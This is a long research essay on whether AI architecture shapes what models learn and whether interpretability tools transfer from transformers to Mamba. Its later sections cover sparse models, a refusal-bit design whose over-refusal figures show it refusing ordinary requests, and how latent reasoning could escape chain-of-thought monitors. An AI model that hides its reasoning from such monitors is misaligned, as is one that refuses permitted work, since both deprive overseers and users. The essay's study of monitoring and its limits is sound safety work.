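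On ordinary test sentences, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a diagnostic set that includes pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does.

| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean | Standard deviation |
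|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% | below 1 point |
| Shared words, second sentence does not follow | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 points |
| Subject and object swapped (part of the row above) | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 points |

Guessing would score 50% on the separating cases, so even the best copies were only slightly better than chance. But the copies varied in how much they used the shortcut. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work by Juneja and colleagues found that copies relying on the shortcut and copies using syntax lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. Small changes to the parameters would therefore not turn one kind into the other.

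This spread would easily hide a moderate effect of architecture. Suppose a second architecture averaged 10 points higher on the shared-words test, with the same standard deviation of 12 points. If researchers trained one model of each, the second architecture's model would score lower more than a quarter of the time. They would need about 23 models of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

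The true baseline for BERT may be even larger, because the researchers repeated only the fine-tuning. In the question-formation experiments, scores for the SRN with content-based attention also varied widely across seeds, from 17% to 90%, and the lowest score equals the GRU's median. The difference between the two architectures is convincing only because each median comes from 100 runs.

### The missing comparison of agents

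None of these experiments shows whether different architectures would learn different goals in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward agents, and Shah and colleagues gathered examples from several systems without comparing architectures. There does not seem to be a controlled study of convolutional, recurrent and transformer agents trained on the same ambiguous reward, though a study mainly about something else could include such a comparison.

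Such an experiment would be feasible with existing tools:

1. Train a convolutional agent, a version with an added recurrent layer, and a vision transformer on the same CoinRun levels, with the coin always at the end. Tune the learning rate separately for each, and use many seeds.
2. Compare agents that collect the same average reward on new levels of the same kind.
3. Train extra copies with the coin in random places, and others with a reward for reaching the end whether or not the coin is there. This would show whether each architecture can learn either goal.
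4. Move the coin and count how often each original agent passes it and still reaches the end. Exclude levels where the agent dies or gets stuck, because those are failures of capability.
5. Repeat the training with the coin in a random place in 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of levels.

Architectures differ in ways that could lead them to learn different goals. A convolutional filter that detects the coin at the end of a level will also respond to it elsewhere, while a vision transformer could more easily tie the coin to a position on the screen. A recurrent agent could also use the time since the start as a cue. But these are guesses, and the tense task shows that a preference in one setting can be a poor predictor of the preference in another.

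If the outcomes are bimodal, as they were for question formation, researchers would need about 40 seeds of each architecture to distinguish one in which half the seeds learn to pursue the coin from one in which 80% do. The last step would also measure what share of levels must have a moved coin before each agent reliably goes for the coin. If one architecture needed 0.5% and another 5%, a developer could compensate by collecting more varied data, but only if they knew in advance to vary the coin's position.

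## Can the same tools interpret transformers and state-space models?

Moving the coin exposes a wrong goal only if someone thinks to move it. Researchers hope that inspecting a network's internal activity could reveal such a goal even if nobody runs the right test. But as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers developed most of their inspection tools on language transformers. A state-space model has no attention weights to inspect.

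An interpretability tool can work on two architectures even if they use different mechanisms. It works if it correctly identifies what each model computes, and it may then show that the two do the same task differently. It can also fail on a new architecture whose mechanisms are nearly the same, if it is applied to the wrong part of the model.

### What an analyst can read in each layer

An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query q, a key k and a value v. At token i, it compares the query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in proportion:

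α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_{m ≤ i} exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

y_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij v_j

Here d is the length of the query and key lists. The weights for token i are positive and add up to 1, so an analyst can read off each earlier token's share. A layer usually has several attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different queries, keys and values.

A token's attention weight doesn't fully show its influence, because the layer multiplies that weight by the token's value. Many transformers put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) cites a measurement that puts this share at 46.7% on average, and other work showing that the first token's values are small. So a token can receive nearly half the attention and contribute little.

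A Mamba layer has many channels, each with its own state. For one channel, with input x_i and a state h_i of N numbers, the main step is

h_i = Ā_i h_{i−1} + B̄_i x_i

y_i = C_i h_i

where Ā_i = exp(Δ_i A) and B̄_i = Δ_i B_i. The layer computes B_i, C_i and the step size Δ_i from the current token. A is negative and stays fixed after training, so each number in Ā_i lies between 0 and 1. A large Δ_i mostly erases the old state and writes the current token into it strongly, while a small one leaves the state almost unchanged.

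These equations omit a term that passes x_i straight to the output. Before the main step, the layer also uses a small convolution to mix each token with the three before it, and applies the nonlinear function SiLU. After the main step, it multiplies the result by a gate that depends on the current token.

An analyst can read directly from Δ_i which tokens the layer writes strongly to its state. The state is harder to read because it blends all the earlier tokens. Suppose the state is a single number, with Ā = 0.5 and B̄ = 1 at every step. Inputs of 2 then 0 leave a state of 1, and so do inputs of 0 then 1, so the state alone does not show which token it came from.

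### Rewriting Mamba as attention

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, recovered a weight for each pair of tokens by substituting each state into the next. For the third token, this gives

y_3 = C_3 B̄_3 x_3 + C_3 Ā_3 B̄_2 x_2 + C_3 Ā_3 Ā_2 B̄_1 x_1

and in general y_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α̃_ij x_j, with

α̃_ij = C_i (Ā_i Ā_{i−1} ··· Ā_{j+1}) B̄_j

The numbers α̃_ij form an implicit attention matrix. Mamba never computes this matrix when it runs, but the rewriting is exact for the state-space step, so an analyst can calculate it afterwards and plot it like ordinary attention.

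Implicit weights can be negative and don't add up to 1, so they are not shares of a total. They also depend on every token between j and i, through the product of the Ā terms. If each Ā is 0.9, a token ten steps back keeps a factor of 0.35. If one of those ten steps has an Ā of 0.1 instead, the factor drops to 0.04, and the weights of all earlier tokens shrink too. In an attention layer, a token in between can reduce another token's weight only by taking some of the total itself.

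Mamba also has far more matrices to look at. A small vision transformer in the paper has 3 heads per layer, while the comparable Mamba model has 384 channels, each with its own matrix. Ali and colleagues therefore averaged over channels and combined the layers using attention rollout, a method other researchers had developed for transformers. On standard tests of such explanations, the resulting maps did about as well as those from transformers of similar size.

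The implicit matrix leaves out the convolution, SiLU and the gate. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, included these and wrote the output of the whole layer as a sum of one contribution per source token:

y_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} T_i(x_j)

Each T_i(x_j) is a vector whose magnitude measures how much token j contributed at position i. These magnitudes form one map per layer, whereas a Mamba model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of at least 1,024 channels each, or more than 49,000 separate implicit matrices.

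SiLU makes an exact split into each token's part impossible in a standard Mamba. The convolution adds several tokens together before SiLU acts on the sum, and SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs. For example, SiLU(2) is 1.76, while SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each token's part separately and accept the error, which nearly tripled from the first third of the layers to the last. They also trained a version of Mamba-2 without this SiLU, which makes the split exact. Its translation score was 83.3, compared with 83.6 for a standard model with the same kind of extra training.

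They tested the maps on two tasks where the right answer is known. In the copying task, each copied token should depend on its original. In German-to-English translation, each English word should depend on the German word that human annotators matched with it. The table shows the simplest version of LATIM. The translation results use each method's best layer.

| Test | Implicit attention | LATIM |
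|---|---|---|
| Copying, Mamba (average precision, higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Copying, Mamba-2 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Translation, Mamba (alignment error, lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Translation, Mamba-2 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

The copying result is stronger evidence than the translation result, because a model can't copy a random string without using the original, while a translation model could rely on words that no annotator would match. MambaLRP, a method that traces relevance backwards through all the layers of the original Mamba, also came close on the translation test, with an error of 0.47. LATIM's method of combining all layers did worse, with an error of 0.69, so LATIM's advantage depends partly on choosing the right layer.

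The maps can also help explain failures. A 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model often gave the wrong number when it was shown several keys, each paired with a number, and asked for one of the numbers. LATIM's map showed that the model did not consistently draw on the correct key. The implicit attention map did not show this and often highlighted misleading tokens.

### Do the two architectures learn the same features?

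An attention map shows where information comes from but not what it is. To compare what the models represent, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes a list x of a model's internal activations and rebuilds it from a larger set of features:

f_k(x) = ReLU(w_k · x + b_k)

x̂ = Σ_k f_k(x) d_k

Here f_k(x) is the strength of feature k, and d_k is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so only a few are active on any token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a closing bracket or a return statement in code.

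The researchers compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Both have 768-dimensional activations and were trained on The Pile with the same tokenizer. Pythia is larger mostly because it uses separate parameters for reading and predicting tokens. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24, because each transformer layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, while each Mamba layer is a single block that does both jobs. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer's output and recorded how strongly each feature activated on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature, in any layer, whose activation correlated with it most closely.

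They also measured two baselines. One compared Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random seed. The other compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia.

| Where the researchers looked for the best match | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Pythia with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Because SAE training is unstable, the mean correlation is only 0.81 even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. It falls to 0.76 when the model's seed changes and to 0.74 when the architecture changes as well. Most of the drop from 1 to 0.74 therefore comes from SAE training, and the figure doesn't show that a quarter of what Pythia represents is missing from Mamba. Wang, Ge and colleagues found almost no similarity when they compared individual neurons instead of SAE features, so the choice of tool can determine whether two architectures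 look alike.

For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the second Pythia. For 90% of Pythia's features, the difference in correlation was between −0.22 and +0.14. Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. For instance, a feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually had its match near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. The same comparison with RWKV, another recurrent language model, gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

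There are reasons not to conclude that architecture hardly matters:

- The seed baseline comes from one extra Pythia model, so its own variation is unknown.
- Mamba has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidate features. A best match from a larger pool tends to score higher, which may make Mamba look slightly closer to Pythia than it is.
- The best matches are mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a digit or a suffix. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because both responded to the same theme but with different strengths on different examples.
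- SAEs capture only some of what a model represents, and rare features that they miss could differ more.

Features with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning, so many of the failed matches may be noise from SAE training.

The few features without a match could still be informative. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* found matches for all but 0.02% of features and examined the exceptions. It concluded that Mamba's fixed-size state may force several concepts into one feature at rigid boundaries in syntax or document structure. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

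### The same algorithm, one position later

Two models could have matching features and still combine them differently. To check this, Wang, Ge and colleagues studied induction, in which a model that has seen token A followed by token B predicts B when A appears again. In a transformer, two attention heads usually do this together. One head adds information about A to the position of B. When A appears again, the other head uses that information to find B's position and copies B.

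The researchers used path patching to look for Mamba's version. They ran the model on a text with A B and on another with a different token in place of B. They moved one internal value from the second run into the first and measured how far B's score, a logit, fell. A fall of 9 makes B about 8,000 times less likely relative to any other token.

Replacing the state in layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10. Layer 20 had an effect of 0.7 to 2.0. Most other layers had little effect, though layer 12 had one of about 2 when the two As were 64 or 128 tokens apart. The researchers then replaced the input to the state in layer 17, one position at a time:

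| Position of the replaced input | Change in the score for B |
|---|---|
| A | 0.0 |
| B | 0.0 |
| First token after B | −9.1 to −16.8 |
| Second token after B | −0.3 to +0.5 |

Mamba therefore writes B into its state one position late, which Wang, Ge and colleagues call the "off-by-one" pattern. Further patching showed that the convolution gathers A and B and delivers both at the next token. The convolution also covers the current token, so Mamba could store B immediately, and the researchers don't know why it doesn't.

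The researchers conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm, since both join each token to the one before it, store the pair, and look it up later. This reasonably describes the steps, but the researchers judged the similarity by inspection rather than measuring it.

The delay can mislead anyone using a tool designed for transformers. An analyst who patched only the input at B would see no effect and might conclude that layer 17 does not store B. An implicit attention map would highlight the token after B, because its columns refer to inputs after the convolution. LATIM includes the convolution, so it can assign the contribution to B itself.

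*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found the same delay in a larger model and on a different task. The model, with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, read short texts that stopped just before a name. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren visit an office, and then Lauren and Isaac hand over a necklace. The model had to name the recipient, here Lucas, and was right about 96% of the time.

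*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* tested which layers move information between tokens when the model identifies a sentence's indirect object. In a transformer, only attention does this, but Mamba can use either the convolution or the state, so the experiment had to block both. It started with every layer blocked and restored them one at a time, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until the model was about 90% accurate. Layers 39 and 15 were in every set of restored layers, and layer 39 was always restored first. The convolution in layer 39 moved each name one position forward before the state stored it.

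The researchers could also control the model's answer by averaging the activations for a name in layer 39 and using the averages to replace one name with another. This suggests that the layer represents names as directions, with different directions for the first and second mention. Automated tools for finding circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task, also found small, usable circuits in Mamba.

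Ensign and Garriga-Alonso describe these results as initial evidence that circuit tools work well on Mamba. The results don't show that Mamba and transformers solve the task in the same way, because the researchers did not trace a matching transformer.

### Tools that transfer with little change

An early test covered methods that don't depend on attention at all. Paulo and colleagues (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three of them on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV:

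- Steering vectors change behaviour by adding a direction to the model's activations. Researchers find the direction by averaging the difference between activations for paired examples, such as factual and made-up answers.
- The tuned lens translates activations in a middle layer into a prediction of the next token. In transformers, these predictions improve steadily with depth.
- Probes are simple classifiers trained on activations. In transformers, they can recover the right answer to a question even after fine-tuning has taught the model to give a wrong one.

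Ensign and Garriga-Alonso report that all three methods transferred to Mamba. Barez and colleagues are a little more cautious, saying that such methods have had varying success outside transformers. They list knowledge editing, which changes a stored fact, among the methods that researchers have adapted.

One likely reason the tools transfer is that both architectures have a residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Steering vectors, the tuned lens, probes and the SAEs described above can all work on this total, and none of them depends on how a layer produced its output. Methods that analyze a layer's internal computation, such as attention maps and path patching, have to be adapted.

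The probe result is the most relevant to alignment, because a developer wants to know when a model gives an answer that its internal activations contradict. Steering is also relevant, since the refusal direction is a steering direction. But a successful steering vector shows only that a direction influences behaviour. Two models could respond to the same kind of intervention through quite different mechanisms.

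### Learning from examples

Models with different architectures can also learn from examples in the prompt (in-context learning), but not equally well on every task. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?*, found that SSMs had trouble with decision trees and retrieval, while transformers had trouble with sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few of the input bits add up to an odd number. A hybrid did well on all the tasks. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, found that only transformers and an SSM called Based fully succeeded at associative recall, and argue that it is hard to tell why from scores alone.

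*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) gives one theoretical account of what in-context learning requires. It divides the task into assembling evidence, maintaining a belief and addressing, and compares what broad classes of attention and state-space models can represent. The analysis covers a form of linear regression, but experiments with Mamba-2 and Llama-type transformers suggest that it applies more widely.

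*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) looked for function vectors, a known transformer mechanism, in other architectures. In transformers, a function vector is a summary of the task carried in the output of certain attention heads. Researchers compute one by giving the model many prompts with examples of the same task, such as naming capitals, and averaging the head's output at the last token. If they add this average to the head's output on a prompt without examples, the model often still performs the task.

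They examined three transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two hybrids, all with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In 17 tasks, the model had to recall something it knew, and in 16 it had to classify a text, for instance by sentiment. The models' performance was qualitatively similar but not matched. On the classification tasks, correct examples helped the transformers, Mamba and one hybrid, Hymba, but barely helped Mamba-2 and the other hybrid, Zamba2, whose layers are mostly Mamba-2. When the researchers consistently swapped the labels, so that a model could not rely on what it already knew, all the models learned from the examples, and those with attention gained most.

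On the retrieval tasks, adding function vectors improved the performance of the transformers, Mamba and both hybrids, but had little effect on Mamba-2. In the hybrids, most of the improvement came from the attention heads, which fits the earlier evidence that attention does the retrieval in those models. But when the researchers replaced the outputs of the selected heads with uninformative averages, Mamba-2 got worse by about as much as the other models. They conclude that Mamba-2 uses these heads for something else, and suggest that each head may be too small to hold a summary of the task.

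This is an example of a tool that gives a clear answer for two architectures and a puzzling one for a third. It does not show what mechanism Mamba-2 uses instead. The comparison also has some weaknesses:

- The models had different training data. The transformers Qwen and Llama differed somewhat from each other internally as well, even though their attention layers are similar.
- The original Mamba has no separate heads, so the researchers treated each of its layers as one. A "head" was therefore a whole layer in Mamba but a small part of one in Mamba-2.
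- Function vectors worked much less reliably on the classification tasks in every architecture, so they do not fully explain in-context learning in transformers either.

Even with these weaknesses, the results are evidence against treating state-space models as a single category, because on this measure Mamba was closer to the transformers than to its successor.

### How representations change from layer to layer

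The strongest claims that the two architectures differ come from studies of the overall geometry of their representations. In *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) gave models inputs of about 2,000 tokens and measured how similar the tokens' representations were to one another in each layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They also trained probes on the last token's representation in the final layer to find the relevant item in the input, such as the key-value pair that held the answer. All the models had 2.7 or 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on The Pile.

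| Model | Similarity between tokens in most layers | Probe accuracy, 300 tokens | Probe accuracy, 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (transformer) | about 0.9 | 88.7% | 53.1% |
| Pythia (transformer) | about 0.7 | 95.9% | 60.9% |
| Mamba | about 0.1 | 93.0% | 41.7% |
| Mamba-2 | about 0.3 | 86.0% | 38.2% |

In the transformers, similarity between tokens stayed high through most of the network, then fell to about 0.3 near the end. In Mamba, it instead rose from about layer 40 and reached 0.7 in the last of the 64 layers.

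To test whether this came from architecture or training, Hoang and colleagues measured networks with random parameters. In GPT-Neo, similarity was already 0.75 to 1 before training, while in Mamba-2 it was at most about 0.25. They conclude that transformers make tokens alike by design and that SSMs learn to do so. The control is useful, but it shows only that the transformer starts out that way. Training could have removed the similarity, and it may have remained for a different reason.

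Similar tokens also need not have lost any information. Suppose every token's representation consists of a part that all tokens share, with length s, and an individual part of length u that is unrelated to the others. The cosine similarity between any two tokens is then

s² / (s² + u²)

If the shared part is three times as long as the individual part, the similarity is 0.9, even though the individual parts are completely distinct. The probes support this reading, because at 2,000 tokens they recovered more from the transformers than from the SSMs, although the transformers' tokens looked more alike.

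Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, whose paper is the source of the claim that transformers and SSMs organise their representations in opposite geometric ways, reached a similar conclusion about the dominant direction they found in Pythia. That direction does not inherently hold more conceptual information. When they compressed the representations to see how much of the space each model uses, the two architectures had closely matched capacities. The architectures do differ in geometry, but we can infer little from that about what the models know.

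Other differences that look architectural depend on the task or the particular model. *Task Structure Reverses Layerwise State Encoding in Sequence Models* (Jiang, 2026) examined where in a network a probe can read the answer to a problem. On parity, the answer appeared late and suddenly in Mamba and other recurrent networks, but gradually in the transformer. On a task with nested brackets, the pattern reversed. The same reversal occurred in Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M after fine-tuning, so testing only one of these tasks would have made a task-dependent difference look like a property of the architecture.

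Hoang and colleagues found something similar for the smoothness of change from one layer to the next, where lower scores mean smoother change. At 2,000 tokens, Mamba scored 0.19 and Mamba-2 scored 1.93, with both transformers in between. They attribute smoothness to the design of individual models rather than to the type of architecture.

In practice, the architectures differ in which layer is best to probe. Probe accuracy peaked around layer 10 of 32 in the transformers, between layers 4 and 14 of 64 in Mamba-2, and at about layer 28 or later of 64 in Mamba. A monitor moved to another architecture at the same relative depth could therefore miss information held in a different layer.

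### One circuit among several

Mamba-2 also poses a problem for researchers who locate mechanisms by the common method of finding the units that respond most strongly to something and treating them as the circuit responsible for it. Jiang and Zhang tested this method on tokens that mark boundaries, such as the start of a text or a new line. Mamba and Mamba-2 tend to have large step sizes Δ at these tokens, so these tokens are a rough counterpart to the first token in a text, which transformers attend to heavily.

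The method worked in the original Mamba, where each channel has its own Δ. Switching off the channels that responded specifically to the start of a text damaged the next eight predictions far more than switching off the same number of random channels. For Mamba-2, where all the channels in a head share one Δ, Jiang and Zhang chose two sets of heads by different rules. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, set A contained 254 heads that responded specifically to the start of a text. Set B contained the heads with the strongest response overall, only 13 of which were also in set A. The table shows how much switching off each set raised the loss, compared with switching off random sets of the same size.

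| Heads switched off | Just after the start of a text | When predicting a new line |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | +1.70 nats | +6.79 nats |
| Set B | +2.40 nats | +7.34 nats |
| Set A without the shared heads | +0.82 nats | +6.58 nats |
| Set B without the shared heads | −0.16 nats | +1.68 nats |

Each full set looks like the circuit when examined alone. The shared heads explain some of the overlap in effect, particularly just after the start of a text, but in both columns at least one set's remainder still does damage without them. In a smaller Mamba-2, with 1.3 billion parameters, the damage came from set B's remainder.

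The signal used to identify the heads also did not cause the effect. Changing Δ itself in set A moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the output of the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. This resembles the function-vector result, where Mamba-2's heads also mattered but not through the signal the tool measured.

The heads in set A are nevertheless important. With them switched off, the larger Mamba-2 failed all 30 trials of a retrieval task that it had passed every time before. Switching off one random set of the same size left all 30 correct. But an analyst who monitored or edited only the heads the tool found could miss others that perform the same function.

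Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing one Δ across a head spreads a function over overlapping sets of units. Grouping the original Mamba's channels at random did not reproduce the pattern, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two models also differ in state size and training. In four Pythia models, they found few heads that responded to exactly two kinds of boundary, and those heads had little effect. This is weaker evidence for a unique circuit in transformers than a test with two nearly separate sets would be. Their advice, which applies to any architecture, is to select the units in a second way and then switch off those that appear in only one of the two sets.

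### How much the tools explain in transformers

An interpretability tool may work equally well on Mamba and a transformer but still have serious limits on both. Barez and colleagues conclude that current interpretability methods leave many behaviours unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. They also report the argument that fully understanding a model's mechanisms before deployment may be impractical, and they recommend combining interpretability tools with other safety measures.

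An SAE, for example, is a simplified stand-in for the model's activity, and Barez and colleagues warn that it can reproduce that activity while containing features the model does not use. The model could still have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find no sign of one in the SAE. The same doubt applies to the close match between Pythia and Mamba, since their SAEs could be similar while both missing the same things.

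Mixture-of-experts models pose another problem, even when every layer uses ordinary attention. If a researcher replaces an activation in one layer, the routers in later layers may send the token to different experts. The new activation and the new route then both affect the output, and their effects are hard to separate. With 256 or more experts in a layer, there are also far more possible circuits to search. Many current language models use this design, so the obstacle affects more deployed systems than the differences between attention and Mamba do. Some researchers are instead trying to build models that are easier to interpret, such as weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero.

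## Can a model be built to be easier to read without losing capability?

Most interpretability tools are used to decode a finished model. A developer could instead choose a design whose internal activity is easier to follow, or one that has to write its reasoning down. The question is how much capability the developer would give up, or how much more the same capability would cost.

### Why single neurons have several meanings

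A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the separate numbers that make up its internal activity. Two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can fit three features into them by spacing their directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

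To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of its activity with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network recovers 1, 0 and 0 exactly. If the first two are active together, each comes out at half strength. If all three are active, they cancel out. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) explains that such packing is acceptable as long as few features are active at once, which is true of most text.

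The packing makes the network harder to interpret. In this example, the neuron that holds the first number changes for all three features, so you can't tell from its value alone which feature is present. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to undo the packing after training.

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to discourage it in advance with a new activation function, the softmax linear unit:

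SoLU(x)_i = x_i · exp(x_i) / Σ_j exp(x_j)

Four neurons with inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give outputs of about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. If all four inputs are 1, every output is 0.25. A signal concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a signal spread over many neurons shrinks, so training favours giving a feature its own neuron.

### Removing most of the connections

Softmax linear units make activations sparse, but in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) mainly made the weights sparse. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections. Weight sparsity is partly a matter of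 architecture and partly of training recipe, because training determines which connections survive.

To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of internal units that could reach a fixed loss with every other unit held at its average value. They then counted the connections in this circuit.

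The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double marks, and an attention head carries this information to the end of the string. Disabling only the units in the circuits severely harmed performance. That is evidence against a second circuit doing the same job, as Jiang and Zhang found in Mamba-2.

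The researchers also used the circuit for closing nested lists to predict a failure. The circuit detects nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar capability.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run, and they do not expect such models ever to reach the frontier. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its loss and its circuits, but nobody has yet scaled the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. A researcher needed about a day to interpret each of three circuits, and in harder tasks some units still had several meanings.

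Sparse models may therefore be more useful for studying dense ones. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark.

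*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from circuits to single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. However, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Do experts keep features apart?

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models use a kind of sparsity that needs less compute, and developers already choose it for efficiency. Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether it also reduces superposition, using toy models that compressed and rebuilt a list of independent features. The largest comparison used 100 features. The dense model had 20 internal dimensions, and the MoEs divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

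The dense model packed the most features into each dimension, and models with more experts packed fewer. One reason is that features routed to different experts cannot interfere when only one expert is active.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that features are cleaner when a smaller share of the experts is active. But in the 100-feature comparison that share stayed between 20% and 25%, so the result shows an effect of the number of experts rather than the share active. In another set of experiments, one expert was active out of a total of one, two or three. Features became cleaner as the share fell, but those models had only two or three features.

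The models were not quite equal in capability, since the dense model rebuilt its input with an error 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In a smaller example, the dense model stored ten features and the MoE eight, so the MoE's features may be cleaner partly because it stores fewer of them. These results are a reason to test real language models, where an MoE would be easier to read only if the benefit of cleaner features outweighed the difficulty that routing adds to tracing circuits.

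### One readable decision

A less ambitious approach is to make a single decision readable. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, and inserted a narrow channel halfway through its layers. One bit in the channel records whether the prompt is safe. The other bits turned out to affect mainly style and wording.

They trained the model in two stages:

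1. They taught the new module to classify 36,000 prompts as safe or unsafe, leaving the original model unchanged.
2. They trained the upper layers on 9,000 harmless prompts, each paired with a helpful answer when the bit was 1 and a refusal when it was 0. The prompts were identical, so only the bit indicated which response to produce.

An operator can read the bit or set it by hand. With the bit set to 0, the model refused every request. With the bit set to 1, it answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, compared with 94.8% for the original model. When the model set the bit itself, it refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts but answered only 32.8% of the harmless ones. It refused, for example, "How can I kill a Python process?" XSTest includes harmless prompts that sound harmful by design, so the model probably refuses ordinary requests less often.

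The new design also reduced the average success rate of attacks on three sets of harmful questions from 24.1% to about 2.2%. But capability fell, as the accuracy scores show:

| Model | School science (ARC-Easy) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | Broad knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 44.8% | 46.2% | 36.1% |
| Fine-tuned on the same helpful answers | 73.0% | 45.7% | 45.6% | 33.6% |
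| Safe Transformer | 70.7% | 40.3% | 41.7% | 24.0% |

The Safe Transformer scored a third lower than the original model in mathematics. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of mathematics in the training data. However, the fine-tuned model was trained on the same helpful answers and lost only 2.5 points, so most of the loss probably comes from the channel or from the refusal training.

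The safety decision also does not depend only on the bit. With the bit set to 1, the model still refused 39.0% of the harmful prompts, close to the original model's 42.0%. The layers evidently kept much of their earlier refusal behaviour, and an operator cannot detect that behaviour by reading the bit.

### Reasoning that has to pass through text

What a model writes can also make it easier to read. Reasoning models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes automated monitors that read this text and flag signs of harmful intent.

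Standard transformers write their reasoning down partly because of their architecture. While the model computes one token, information moves only upwards through the layers, and a result from the top layer can return to the bottom only as part of the text. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, even frontier models can't solve a complex problem in a single upward pass, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back in.

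Two designs weaken this constraint. A recurrent-depth, or looped, transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. A latent-reasoning model, such as Meta's COCONUT, feeds its final internal activity straight back into the first layer and can take many steps without writing anything.

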